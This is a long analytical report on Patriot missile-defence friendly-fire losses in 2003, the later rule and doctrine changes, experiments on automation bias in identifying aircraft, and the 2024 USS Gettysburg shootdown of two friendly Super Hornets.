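Patriot's "hold fire" control can destroy a missile in flight, so the equipment could do what the board was asking for. A launch that the director had not ordered might have warned him that something was wrong. But if the missiles reached White in less than ten seconds, he had less than ten seconds to notice the launch, understand that the track was false and have somebody press the right switch. As long as he believed the track was a real missile, he had no reason to destroy the interceptors, even if launching them early was a fault in procedure.

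Hawley considered the reprimand unwarranted and called the board's reasoning an obvious case of hindsight bias, in which people who know the outcome overestimate how clear the signs were beforehand. He argued that this crew, like the one that shot down the Tornado, had done what the Army trained it to do. The board's criticism of the Army partly supports him. In a passage Hawley quotes, the board called Patriot "too lethal" a system for crews with such limited training.

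The board's evidence is not public, so its judgement could be sounder than Hawley allows. Alpha's officers did recognise a similar track as false, though they had more time and had not launched. Even so, a reprimand for not aborting would have punished the director for missing the last and least likely chance to save the aircraft. It would not have addressed the order, or the combination of settings that gave the order its effect.

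In December 2004 a spokeswoman for Central Command told The Washington Post that "no disciplinary action was warranted". The Army board's recommendation apparently had no effect, though Hawley does not record the outcome. White's father, who had flown in Vietnam, said that he did not hold the soldiers responsible. By then, the Air Force had long since responded by forbidding Patriot units to fire without its permission, even in self-defence.

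## After 2003: who may authorise a launch, and what the rules now require

Patriot units belonged to the Army, but the Air Force had operational control of them. After the loss of the F/A-18, the Air Force required its own controlling authority to approve each Patriot launch. Until then, a crew that believed a missile was heading for its battery could fire on its own judgement, as the crew that shot down the Tornado had done.

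Hawley thought the new rule "took Patriot out of the fight", because a ballistic missile often arrives before permission does. The request has to go from the battery through battalion headquarters to the Air Force, and the answer has to come back. If three links each took five seconds in each direction, the messages alone would take 30 seconds. By rough estimate, if the radar detects a missile 60 seconds before impact, the battery has about five seconds to spare, even if nobody deliberates.

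The rule would probably have helped protect the Tornado, because it involved the people who controlled the airspace. It might have done less for the F/A-18, because knowing where every friendly aircraft is does not reveal that a missile track is false.

Patriot did not fire again in that campaign. Hawley adds that, luckily, there were no more ballistic missiles to shoot at. Because the batteries did not fire, the lack of further friendly aircraft losses shows little about whether the rule worked. A proper test would have needed a real missile and an Air Force officer who had to approve the shot in time.

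### Two aircraft in 41,000 sorties

A Defense Science Board task force (2005) spent ten months studying Patriot's performance in the war and published a short summary of its secret report. The task force called the missile defence a substantial success. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and the task force counted eight engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success.

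In this war, Patriot was assigned to stop ballistic missiles and could defend itself against anti-radiation missiles. The batteries that shot down the two friendly aircraft had no assigned role against aircraft.

The task force compared the nine missile engagements with some 41,000 coalition sorties and reported 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile, though the ratio is closer to 4,600. The two aircraft lost amount to one for every 20,500 sorties, or about 0.005 per cent. But Patriot's American crews carried out only 11 engagements, and two of those, or 18 per cent, were against their own side.

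Both figures are correct, and a formula connects them. Let N be the number of friendly sorties, e the chance that a battery shoots down the aircraft on each sortie, and M the number of real missiles, all of which the batteries engage. The expected share of engagements that are mistaken is then Ne / (Ne + M). The table applies the formula to the 2003 war and to two hypothetical cases.

| Case | Friendly sorties | Real missiles | Expected friendly losses | Share of engagements that are mistakes |
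|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 41,000 | 9 | 2 | 18% |
| 100 times as many missiles | 41,000 | 900 | 2 | 0.2% |
| One-tenth of the error rate | 41,000 | 9 | 0.2 | 2.2% |

With so few incoming missiles and so many friendly aircraft, even a tiny error rate means that a large share of launches are mistakes. To bring that share down to 1 per cent in 2003, the batteries would have needed an error rate of about one in 450,000 sorties, about 22 times lower than their actual rate. In the case with 900 missiles, the share is much smaller, but the same number of aircraft are lost.

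A human check can also let real missiles through. If operators had stopped half of the mistaken shots in 2003 but wrongly refused to fire at one real missile in nine, they would have saved one aircraft and let one missile through. At the same rates, in an attack by 900 missiles, they would still save one aircraft but let 100 missiles through. The task force similarly said that Patriot's largely automatic procedures, and crews trained to trust the software, were designed for heavy missile attacks and did not suit the 2003 war.

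Two losses are too few to estimate an error rate precisely. If such losses occur at random, a 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about one in 170,000 sorties to one in 5,700. The number of opportunities for error is also uncertain, because many of the 41,000 flights may never have come near a Patriot battery, while others passed several. The task force thought that batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. If each of about 60 American and allied batteries had observed every sortie once, there would have been nearly 2.5 million observations and one fatal error in every 1.2 million.

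According to Aviation Week, the 32nd Army Air and Missile Defense Command, which handles air defence in the Middle East, brought down more than 1,200 ballistic missiles, cruise missiles and drones in 14 months of conflict with Iran. That is about 86 a month, compared with nine in the 30-day campaign of 2003. The case for automatic fire is stronger at the higher rate, but a friendly pilot is no safer on any given flight.

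One of the three shortfalls named by the Defense Science Board task force was Mode 4 IFF, which had performed "very poorly", as it had in many training exercises. The task force was puzzled that nobody had found the will and the money to fix it. This record makes the Tornado's silent transponder look less like an isolated failure. The task force also wanted safe return corridors so that aircraft would not depend on IFF alone for protection.

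A second problem was that Patriot, the Air Force's radar aircraft and the Navy's Aegis ships had no common picture of the sky. The links and software needed to exchange and match their tracks did not exist, although people assumed that the systems did this routinely. A Patriot battery could be "very much alone". Its closest connection was to battalion headquarters, and that connection was sometimes weak.

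The remaining shortfall was the system's automatic operation. The task force recommended more operator involvement and control, supported by new software, displays and training. This suits the F/A-18 case better than the Tornado case, because the crew that shot down the Tornado had probably ordered the launch and mainly lacked information, which the other two recommendations addressed.

### The vigilance study

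In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, the Army's chief of air defence artillery, asked the Army Research Laboratory how crews could be alert at the right moment. He described their work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". He worried about a lack of vigilance and about crews who trusted the computer completely without understanding what their screens showed.

Hawley and his colleagues examined the two losses and watched crews train. They did not measure alertness or compare crews in different modes, so the study cannot show how much difference vigilance made. Laboratory findings on over-trust in machines support its general argument.

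Despite the project's name, the team put most of the blame on decisions made years before the war. Hawley wrote in 2007 that the trouble began with "undisciplined automation", in which designers automated what they could and left the rest to the operators. Nobody had worked out exactly what the remaining tasks were, or whether a person could do them. Developers knew that the computer sometimes misclassified tracks and assumed that operators would compensate, but the Army never tested that assumption.

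This is a serious gap for a safeguard that depends on the operator. The Army had evidence about the radar and the missile, but it assumed that the soldier's judgement would be there when needed. Its testing rules encouraged this assumption by classing soldier performance as a support issue rather than as part of system performance. Evaluators relied heavily on questionnaires and interviews with users, who, as Hawley pointed out, were often unaware of the gaps in their own knowledge of a new system.

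In October 2004 the team recommended that the Army redesign the operators' role so that soldiers, rather than the computer, really decided whether to fire, and that it reconsider how much expertise the job required. On the first point, Hawley held that an operator who accepts the computer's recommendation uncritically is not in effective control, even if he presses the switch.

Crews under constant attack may have a different problem from Vane's. In Aviation Week, the command chief warrant officer of the 32nd Army Air and Missile Defense Command describes soldiers who know the enemy is targeting them and go into a "high-vigilance, high-focus mode". He is one senior soldier praising his own troops, but frequent attacks plausibly do prevent boredom. They also give a crew good reason to expect that the next ambiguous track is hostile, as the crew of USS Vincennes did.

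### A better standby

After 2003, some Patriot units routinely kept their launchers on standby, even though standby had contributed to the loss of the F/A-18. Hawley called this a poor way to prevent automatic launches in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011). The Army replaced it with a control named Weapon Safe, which he said had the same effect without the downside.

Under Weapon Safe, operators must explicitly consent to engaging a track. This addresses the misunderstanding of April 2003, because an officer who consents to a shot at a particular track can hardly think he is only preparing.

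Hawley gives no technical description of the control, so it is unclear how it differs from manual mode or whether a crew can switch it off for the whole battery at once. If so, switching it off while the computer holds a qualifying track might cause the same surprise. The control also does not change how the system classifies tracks.

The Army also planned to move the decision to fire out of the battery's control station. Hawley reported that by 2007 the air defence branch had implicitly accepted that it was no longer viable for two people in a van to conduct engagements. The branch designed a Fire Coordination Center for battalion headquarters, modelled on the combat information centre of an Aegis cruiser. A larger team there, with more information, would decide whether to fire.

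The new centre had to give the team a better picture in time for the decision. Hawley put the time available in the Tornado case at less than 10 seconds, far below the British board's estimate of about one minute. If he is right, there would have been almost no time for consultation. The comparison with Aegis is not entirely reassuring either, because Vincennes had such a centre.

### Similar errors in later tests

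In 2006 the Army ran an operational test of the centre and of new software meant to correct the faults of 2003. Hawley's team helped to evaluate it. In the months before the test, the unit had completed its scheduled training events without reaching the required performance. During the test, friendly fire and the conditions that lead to it were "still all-too-frequent". Batteries dropped tracks or matched them wrongly, and network connections failed.

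Hawley published no count of these errors, and their cause is disputable. The software may still have been unreliable, or an untrained unit may have been unable to use it. He acknowledged that poor preparation undermines a test. The distinction matters less for the safeguard than for the engineers, because the Army would be sending crews with much the same training to war. The Army Evaluation Center concluded that the new version demanded more of operators than the Army's training standard provided. According to Hawley, the request to release the software to units mostly left out the human problems.

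Hawley was a long-standing critic, and the managers of the system he was assessing had ignored him before, but J. Michael Gilmore, the Pentagon's director of operational testing, shared his view of training. In the Armed Forces Journal, Hawley quoted Gilmore's conclusion about the most recent Patriot test, that the system's growing complexity required more expertise than Army training gave.

The Army had made some improvements by then. Instructors added cases resembling those of 2003 and taught crews how to query the computer about a track's classification and identification, as Alpha Battery's officers had done before holding their fire. Hawley thought the most important change was that the Army accepted Patriot could be wrong.

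Hawley thought the rest of the reform was shallow. The new material was mostly added to old courses, whose length hardly changed. His team and the air defence school tested a different method, in which expert instructors led soldiers from a working unit through deliberate practice. The trial went well, and units could afterwards acquire the training equipment, but the Army did little to adopt the method. Its personnel system also kept moving soldiers to other posts before they became proficient, which Hawley thought took several years of full-time work.

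In 2017 he wrote that incidents like those of 2003 still occurred in tests of new software, especially when events departed from the script. Simulators help only partly, because the extreme situations in which a person most needs to intervene are the hardest to reproduce. He regarded such mistakes as "normal accidents", the sociologist Charles Perrow's term for failures that a complex system will sooner or later produce. Training can make them rarer, but with tens of thousands of friendly flights, even an operator who is right about 99 in 100 doubtful tracks may shoot down a friendly aircraft if the computer presents enough of them.

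### Permission and self-defence in the 2020 manual

FM 3-01, the U.S. Army's (2020) air and missile defence manual, describes the chain of permission that crews work under. Army officers command the batteries, but an area air defence commander, usually the commander of the joint force's air component, controls the batteries' fire and sets the rules of engagement, because their missiles fly through airspace that all the services use.

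This commander can delegate engagement authority to regional and sector commanders, and further down. The Army calls the resulting line of people who can authorise a shot the "kill chain", and wants authorisation at "the lowest level possible". That would be a move away from the restriction of 2003. In 2017, Hawley reported that the Air Force still held engagement authority for every Patriot shot.

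To speed up decisions, the Army places a fire control officer and two assistants beside the commander who holds engagement authority. They work around the clock, pass on engagement orders and help to protect friendly aircraft. This puts someone who understands Patriot next to someone who knows where the friendly aircraft are. The team has no direct connection of its own to Link 16, the main military data network, so it passes engagement orders by voice or through its host's equipment.

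The Army delegates the decision to fire to the lowest level for Avenger, a short-range missile system, and for the guns that defend bases against rockets and mortar shells. Their targets appear too late for a request to go up the chain of command. Ballistic missiles can also leave a Patriot crew little time, but a Patriot missile reaches much further into airspace that friendly aircraft use, and a mistake can kill people a long way from the battery.

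Under the manual, the right of self-defence is inherent in all rules of engagement, and commanders at every level must do whatever is necessary to protect their forces against air or missile attack. This is hard to reconcile with an Air Force veto that extends even to self-defence. The orders for a particular theatre, which are usually secret, may resolve the conflict. If the manual's principle applies without qualification, a crew that saw the same thing as the crew that fired on the Tornado could again fire without asking permission.

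The criteria for treating a target as hostile depend on its type. An aircraft may count as hostile if it attacks, appears to be about to attack, or fails to give an appropriate friendly code, so a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder may count as hostile. A ballistic missile generally counts as hostile because of its trajectory, without a separate check of whose it is. If the computer misclassifies a friendly aircraft as a ballistic missile, that single error can therefore also cause the aircraft to be identified as hostile.

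The same weakness affects any rule that sets manual mode for aircraft and automatic mode for ballistic and anti-radiation missiles. The Tornado would have fallen under automatic mode. Scharre reports that the Army later ordered manual mode for anti-radiation missiles too, but the choice of mode still depends on how the computer classifies each track.

Under the manual, the team that controls fire has separate functions for identifying targets and deciding on engagements, but one person may perform both when combat is light to moderate. This saves staff, but it may leave no second person responsible for questioning a false track in quiet periods, when it is more likely to stand out as odd.

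The isolation that worried the Defense Science Board has persisted. In 2020 the U.S. Army was still developing a common network, the Integrated Air and Missile Defense Battle Command System, to connect sensors and launchers that used incompatible interfaces. Aviation Week reports that fighting Iran has led the Army's Space and Missile Defense Command to review its strategy and move away from deploying Patriot batteries that operate in isolation.

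### Directive 3000.09 and "positive human control"

The Pentagon's general policy is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which it issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The 2023 text requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each shot.

The directive distinguishes weapons by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, which roughly describes Patriot in manual mode. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets by itself. If an operator can stop it, the directive calls it operator-supervised, and Patriot in automatic mode fits that description.

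New autonomous weapons normally need approval from senior officials before development and again before the forces receive them. The 2023 text exempts operator-supervised weapons that defend manned installations, vehicles or ships against very fast or very numerous attacks. The exemption covers only weapons meant to hit objects such as missiles, not people. It reflects the same shortage of time that led the Army to use automatic mode. But because it depends on what the weapon is meant to hit, it does not protect a pilot whose aircraft is misidentified as a missile.

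Exempt weapons must still meet the directive's other standards, including realistic testing, adequate training, and controls that show trained operators the state of the weapon and give them clear procedures for switching functions on and off. A similar order today to bring launchers to ready would raise the question of whether the controls met the last of these standards, because the officer who gave the order in 2003 apparently did not realise that the battery was in automatic mode.

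Hawley saw the Pentagon's policy as similar to the older legal requirement for "positive human control" over air defence weapons, which nobody had clearly defined. The Army's 2020 manual does define "positive control", but as a way of managing airspace by tracking and identifying aircraft electronically. That definition does not specify who must approve a launch or what they must know first.

"Appropriate levels of human judgment" is also open-ended, and there is a case for leaving it so. A rule strict enough for an aircraft that a crew can watch for several minutes might make it impossible to defend against a ballistic missile. But almost any arrangement with a person at the console could be said to satisfy a phrase this broad. By 2017 Hawley doubted that even good training would be enough. He thought it unreasonable in many respects to expect people to supervise a complex automated weapon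 reliably, and he was no longer sure what "adequately trained" meant for that task.

Governments have been discussing similar questions under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, and a formal group of experts has met at the United Nations in Geneva since 2017. In 2019 the member states endorsed eleven non-binding guiding principles, including that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons. In 2023 they told the group to draft elements of a possible agreement on autonomous weapons and to finish before the convention's review conference in late 2026. The group works by consensus, so a single government can block a text. Its members have disagreed about whether new law is necessary and how much human control it should require. In air defence, a duty to approve every shot would rule out automatic mode, while a duty to supervise would leave Patriot much as it is.

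## Experiments on whether operators catch a machine's mistakes

Requiring a person's consent protects a friendly aircraft only if that person refuses when the machine is wrong. In Patriot's manual mode, the operator has to judge the computer's recommendation mostly from what the computer displays. The danger is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it. Psychologists distinguish errors of commission, in which someone acts on wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which someone fails to act because the machine gave no alarm. Ordering fire at a wrongly labelled aircraft is an error of commission, while failing to stop the computer from firing at it in automatic mode is closer to an error of omission.

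People can also distrust a machine too much, which researchers call algorithm aversion. In air defence, this could mean refusing to fire at a real missile. An experiment that counts only wrong launches would give a perfect score to an operator who never fires.

### Wrong advice about a picture of an aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave 9,000 adults in nine countries a simple version of the operator's task. Each participant saw ten pictures of aircraft and had 10 or 7 seconds to decide whether each one belonged to their own country or to an enemy. The shapes of the wings and tail gave the answer, but part of the aircraft was hidden. An adviser, described as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, then usually gave an opinion, and the participant could keep or change the first answer. The researchers made the advice right or wrong at random, so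 it was wrong about half the time.

Participants changed 23 per cent of their answers after getting advice. People with a moderate background in AI were the most likely to change an answer on an algorithm's advice, with an estimated chance of 25 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for those with the least background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Half of the advice was right, so changing an answer was not necessarily a mistake.

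Participants changed their answers about 3.5 percentage points more often on the harder pictures. This is weak evidence about time pressure, because those pictures also hid more of the aircraft and always came last.

In May 2025 the researchers gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were no older than 25. The researchers looked for automation bias only in the easier rounds, where a careful participant could work out the right answer from the picture.

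| | Civilians | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice, without time pressure | 52% | 77% |
| Switched to a wrong answer, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Switched to a wrong answer, as a share of rounds with wrong AI advice (model estimate) | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Switched to a wrong answer after starting with the right one (rough calculation) | 35% | 11% |

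The last row is this report's calculation, not the study's. It divides each model estimate by the group's accuracy in practice, because wrong advice cannot mislead someone who has already made the same mistake. If participants were less accurate under time pressure, the true figures would be higher. The cadets' result is also imprecise because it rests on only 20 errors.

On these figures, the cadets resisted wrong advice roughly nine times out of ten. But they had seen the aircraft and formed their own view before the advice arrived. A Patriot operator sees a symbol that the computer has already labelled. He has no picture of the aircraft to check the label against, and he may not have formed a judgement of his own before seeing it.

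Kahn and colleagues think military education and experience with AI may explain why the cadets did better, though they say they cannot prove it. The cadets were also much better at the task. The civilians scored 52 per cent in practice, barely better than chance with two possible answers, and someone who is guessing has little reason to reject advice. The gap between the groups remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores and AI background, so neither seems to explain all of it.

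They also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of rounds. That would be a serious problem in a missile attack, but the figure is probably misleading. For the cadets, it means 229 rejections in roughly 260 rounds with correct advice, which is plausible only if the count includes people who were right from the start and had nothing to change.

Their historical example of algorithm aversion also contains an error. They write that Aegis correctly identified Iran Air Flight 655 as an airliner and that the crew of USS Vincennes rejected that identification, but Aegis could not identify the type of aircraft.

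### Consent against veto

The effect of requiring an operator's consent, rather than giving him a veto, depends partly on his workload. In a hypothetical example, a machine selects 100 real missiles and, by mistake, 100 friendly aircraft. The operator has time to examine only 60 of each. He stops nine out of ten shots at the friendly aircraft he examines and allows every shot at the missiles he examines.

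| | Friendly aircraft fired at | Real missiles fired at |
|---|---|---|
| Consent: no launch without an order | 6 | 60 |
| Veto: launch unless the operator stops it | 46 | 100 |

Nearly all the difference comes from tracks the operator never reached. If he had time for all of them, both arrangements would lead to ten shots at friendly aircraft and 100 at missiles. Consent would then be safer only if having to order a shot made him judge it more carefully. That is plausible, because people tend to blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, according to research Kahn and colleagues cite. An operator might hesitate to order a doubtful shot but let the computer take it.

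A small experiment for the Army, run while Patriot was entering service, came close to testing this. Chinnis, Cohen and Bresnick describe it in *Human and Computer Task Allocation in Air Defense Systems* (1985), and Hawley was one of the technical reviewers. The 24 participants, recruited from schools and universities in northern Virginia, watched aircraft symbols move down a screen for about a minute each and decided which were hostile. They classified 28,800 aircraft in total.

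Each participant worked in three modes. In the manual mode, every aircraft began as unknown, and the system destroyed only those the participant selected. In the override mode, the computer labelled every aircraft, and the system destroyed the hostile ones unless the participant reversed the label. In the screening mode, the computer labelled an aircraft only when at least three of its four identification cues agreed, and it referred the rest to the participant. The researchers also calculated how the computer would have done alone.

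The aid was unreliable. In the simulation, the best cue was right 76 per cent of the time and each of the others 60 per cent. If the cues were independent, even the best way of combining the computer's four would have misidentified between a quarter and a third of the aircraft.

When a new aircraft appeared every 11 seconds, all three arrangements with a person did better than the computer alone. When one appeared every four seconds, only screening kept the full benefit of having a person involved.

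This may be because of how often the computer would have prompted participants for help. Its four cues would split evenly for about a third of the aircraft, so at the faster pace it would have prompted them about once every 12 seconds. That is close to the pace they had managed comfortably when they were looking at every aircraft.

The override arrangement was a veto, and it was less useful when participants were busy. In the manual arrangement, the computer offered no identification for participants to approve, so it was not consent in Patriot's sense. The experiment therefore compared a veto with unaided human judgement, and did not test whether people check a recommendation more carefully when their approval is necessary. To test that, researchers would have to show the same crews the same recommendations under a veto rule and a consent rule, changing only what happens if nobody acts.

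*Real-Time Expert System Interfaces, Cognitive Processes, and Task Performance* describes an experiment on displays that screen cases and direct operators to those needing most attention. Screening worked for those cases, but on less critical cases that still mattered, operators did better when they could choose where to look.

A screening system can refer a target to a person only when it detects some sign that its classification is uncertain. This is a particular problem when the system is meant to prevent friendly fire. The Tornado lost in 2003 met the computer's criteria for a missile, so a screening system might never have referred it to a person.

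### What a second checker adds

Requiring two people to agree on a shot can catch more mistakes, but how many more depends on how independently the second person judges. Take a hypothetical case in which a machine wrongly selects 100 friendly aircraft and each of two checkers stops 90 per cent of the wrong shots he sees. The first checker lets ten shots through. The second stops nine of those ten if he makes his mistakes independently, leaving one wrong launch, but all ten remain if he merely repeats the first checker's answer.

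The number of wrong launches is 100 × 0.1 × m, where m is the share of the first checker's misses that the second also misses. The value of m is 0.1 if their errors are independent and 1 if the second copies the first. If the second catches half of the first's misses, five wrong launches remain. The second checker's success rate over all 100 aircraft is a poor guide to m, because the first had already saved 90 of them.

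A second person can miss the same mistakes as the first without being lazy or deferential. Suppose that, of 100 aircraft misidentified as missiles, 90 look odd enough on the screen for any careful person to stop the shot, and the other ten look exactly like missiles. Two careful people who never speak to each other will each stop the same 90 and miss the same ten. In the F/A-18 case of 2003, there were several matching reports of a missile that did not exist.

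Two people can also make the same mistake because they received information in the same order. Adelman and Bresnick (1995), in *Examining the Effect of Information Sequence*, gave Patriot officers in the Army's simulators at Fort Bliss the same information in different orders. Under certain conditions, the order changed how the officers identified an aircraft and what they did about it.

Adelman's *Demonstrating the Effect of Context on the Information Processing* reports the same kind of effect in two-person Patriot teams. When a team could explain away the latest piece of information, its early impression prevailed, but otherwise the latest information counted for more.

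For example, an aircraft might fly down a friendly corridor and then leave it. An officer who attributes the departure to battle damage may keep treating the aircraft as friendly, while one who has no explanation may decide it is hostile. An officer might reach a different conclusion from the same two facts if the aircraft had started outside the corridor and then entered it.

The order effect appeared in teams as well as individuals, and two people at neighbouring consoles receive much of their information in the same order, so a second person does not reliably remove the effect. Someone at another headquarters who receives the information in a different order might be less likely to make the same mistake as the first crew.

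This is better evidence about Patriot than the surveys are, because the participants were experienced officers using simulators of their own system. However, it concerns how people combine information and does not measure how often a crew rejects a wrong recommendation from the computer.

### Showing doubt, adding evidence and practising with errors

One possible remedy is to show the operator the machine's confidence level. Spain and Bliss (2009), in *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, gave 41 people an imperfect aid for detecting targets, and varied whether the aid was expert or novice and whether its stated confidence was 25, 50 or 75 per cent. Participants were more willing to follow an expert aid with high stated confidence.

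People therefore do take notice of a machine's stated confidence, but this helps only if that confidence is lower when the machine is wrong. A computer that based its confidence on how many of its criteria the Tornado met would presumably have shown high confidence in the wrong answer.

The West Point experiment had a similar result. The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser had supposedly "undergone extensive testing and training" as when it was still in testing. The description made almost no difference to the matched civilians. Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust. Trusting a tested adviser more is sensible if the description is accurate, but in the experiment both kinds of adviser were wrong equally often. An officer who relies on assurances about testing is vulnerable if the tests did not cover the situation he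 is in.

Experiments give better support for providing the person with evidence that the machine lacks. Chinnis and colleagues gave participants a fifth cue that the computer did not use, the aircraft's position on the screen. They told participants roughly where friendly and hostile air bases lay, and let them learn from experience how much the position revealed. With this cue, people outperformed the computer at the slower pace.

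The benefit of such evidence depends on its quality. If the fifth cue was the strong one, the computer's four cues allowed at most 65 per cent accuracy, and a perfect participant could have raised this to 77 per cent. If it was one of the weaker cues, a perfect participant could have raised accuracy only from 76 to 77 per cent. A person with no extra cue could at best have equalled a computer that combined its four cues correctly.

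In air defence, the extra evidence might come from another type of sensor, a satellite warning or an air traffic controller. The experiment did not test any of these, but it supports the idea that operators contribute more when they have information of their own. But participants who had to watch everything lost some of the advantage at the faster pace. Chinnis and colleagues had expected this, because earlier research suggested that busy people stop weighing all the evidence and rely on one or two cues.

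Practice with a machine's errors might also help. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. A crew that has never seen its computer fail is therefore probably worse at noticing the first failure. Instructors could put false tracks into exercises, but this might make crews too suspicious of real ones.

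Before each session's measured trials, the students in the 1985 experiment practised by classifying 250 aircraft, and they learned immediately whether each answer was right. A Patriot crew may get no such feedback in war, as the false launches of 1991 showed.

The Army has tested a training tool meant to improve Patriot crews' judgement. In *Enhancing Fire Control Decision-Making with the Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer*, Graves, Blankenbeckler and Stallings (2017) developed computer exercises that take soldiers through the decisions in an imaginary air battle over the south-eastern United States. Tactical control assistants and warrant officers at Fort Bragg rated their own skills before and after trying the exercises. Their ratings improved by a statistically significant amount in six of 11 areas.

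The soldiers found the exercises useful even though the simulation did not reproduce Patriot's secret capabilities, which is encouraging for the format. This is weak evidence that they would catch more machine errors, because people who have just finished a course may feel more skilled without having improved. A stronger test would give trained and untrained crews the same mixture of real and false tracks, and count both the wrong shots and the missiles they let through.

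Kahn and colleagues also cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which concluded that the best designs make users engage critically with a machine's output and verify it independently. Explanations of how the machine reached its answer can backfire if they are too simple or too demanding, especially with people who know little about AI. A Patriot crew may therefore benefit more from a display that makes operators check the track's speed before the engage switch works than from a longer explanation of the label. But the check would take time, and it would not expose a false track moving at a missile's speed.

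### Students at a screen and crews under attack

Horowitz and Kahn argued that the general public could stand in for the military in their experiment, because fairly junior personnel identify aircraft with an aid and there was no reason to expect the public to do it differently. Their later work with cadets undermines this argument, since the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public did. The cadets were also imperfect substitutes for a Patriot crew. They were volunteers on an introductory course in international relations, and most finished the survey in about 12 minutes.

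The cadets' experiment was too short to reproduce the boredom that worried the Army when it commissioned its vigilance study. The advice the cadets received was also wrong about half the time, whereas Patriot's computer may handle thousands of friendly flights correctly before it makes a dangerous mistake. If Lyell and Coiera are right about highly accurate aids, a real crew would be more likely than the cadets to accept that mistake.

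The two kinds of error also have very different consequences. Bertuccelli estimated that failing to fire at a missile could kill thousands of people, while shooting down a friendly aircraft would kill fewer than ten. Suppose a missile would kill 1,000 people and a mistaken shot would kill ten, and let p be the chance that the track is a missile. Firing then leads to fewer expected deaths than holding fire if 1,000 × p is greater than 10 × (1 − p), which is true when p is above about 1 per cent.

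An operator who believed those figures could rationally order fire at a track he thought was probably a friendly aircraft. Better displays or more scepticism about the computer would not necessarily change his decision, though an observer might call it automation bias. If the missile would also kill only ten people, the threshold rises to 50 per cent. Intelligence about enemy warheads can therefore affect how often a crew consents, even if it trusts the computer no more than before.

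The experiments did not reproduce this imbalance. Chinnis and colleagues paid six cents for each correct classification, whether the aircraft was friendly or hostile. The cadets earned a tiny course bonus for finishing the survey, however many aircraft they identified correctly. Participants with so little at stake may be more willing to reject a machine's warning than soldiers who think a missile is about to hit them.

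Even so, the experiments are useful for comparing designs. Too many aircraft in too little time would probably weaken a trained crew's veto as well, though perhaps only at a faster pace than four seconds per aircraft. The students' error rates are much less likely to apply to soldiers.

Crews also work under orders. Kahn and colleagues warn that if standing procedures require personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, mistakes will follow even if no individual operator is biased. They suggest studying this with teams in a laboratory. Such a study would better reflect the situation of the Patriot crews of 2003, who were trained to trust the system, than an experiment in which each participant works alone and is free to disagree.

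## 2024 to 2026: aircraft shot down by their own side in the Red Sea and Kuwait

On the night of 21 December 2024, the American cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two friendly aircraft within about a minute. Its crew was working as a team, under orders and after hours of real attacks. Gettysburg, an Aegis ship like USS Vincennes, was in the Red Sea with the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman. Truman's aircraft had bombed the Houthis, an Iranian-backed armed group in Yemen, that evening.

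The Navy published its 152-page investigation in December 2025 with many passages blacked out. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025) described it as the most heavily redacted of four reports on accidents during the carrier's deployment. *Anatomy of a Fratricide* (Shukla, 2026) has the fullest published timeline. Shukla, an Indian Air Force officer, worked from the redacted report, though he gives the wrong month for its release.

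### Two launches in about a minute

The aircraft were F/A-18F Super Hornets, each with a crew of two, returning to land on the carrier. The first, a tanker, had just refuelled the second. By Shukla's timeline, Gettysburg detected them at 23:23 Greenwich time, already 22 December in the Red Sea. The ship's screens showed both as "unknown". The team in the combat centre believed they were enemy anti-ship cruise missiles, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025).

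At 23:24 the ship's crew radioed that they were "engaging track GB121 with birds", meaning missiles, and fired an SM-2, a long-range anti-aircraft missile. About 40 seconds later they fired another at the second aircraft. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) puts the two launches slightly later, between 23:25 and 23:26. On either timeline, the crew fired the first missile only one or two minutes after detecting the aircraft.

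The first aircraft's crew saw the launch and assumed the ship was shooting at a drone. When the missile turned towards them, they ejected just before it destroyed their aircraft. The second crew saw the explosion and then another missile heading towards them. The pilot lit the afterburners and took evasive action, and the missile's motor burned out before it passed one or two aircraft lengths behind them. The crew of a helicopter landing on Gettysburg at the time had no warning of either launch.

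### Who decided to fire

Three people on Gettysburg took part in the decision to fire: the officer responsible for air defence, the tactical action officer and the captain, Justin Hodges. The investigators attributed the decision to the captain and called it "neither reasonable nor prudent". According to Shukla, the ship fired in self-defence, as did a Patriot crew that fired at a British Tornado in 2003.

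None of the published accounts gives the engagement mode, which may be among the redacted details. Most likely, a person ordered each shot. The investigators wrote of a "decision to engage", the crew announced the first shot before firing it, and the team went through a similar cycle before the second. Auto-Special, the automatic mode of Aegis, would not have required those decisions. This evidence is not proof, however, because a crew can also announce a shot that it is letting the computer fire.

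Gettysburg did not need the carrier's permission to fire. The group worked by "command by negation", under which a subordinate commander acts on his own judgement unless a superior overrules him. Hodges commanded air and missile defence for the whole group, while an officer on Truman controlled the fighters. The radio message before the first launch was therefore notice of a shot that the carrier's staff could still veto. The captain could withhold consent and the staff could veto, but neither safeguard prevented the launches.

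### A silent IFF system

Gettysburg had deployed with known faults in three systems that could have shown the aircraft to be friendly. These were IFF, the Link 16 data network (on which aircraft report their own positions) and the Cooperative Engagement Capability (which lets ships and aircraft combine their radar data).

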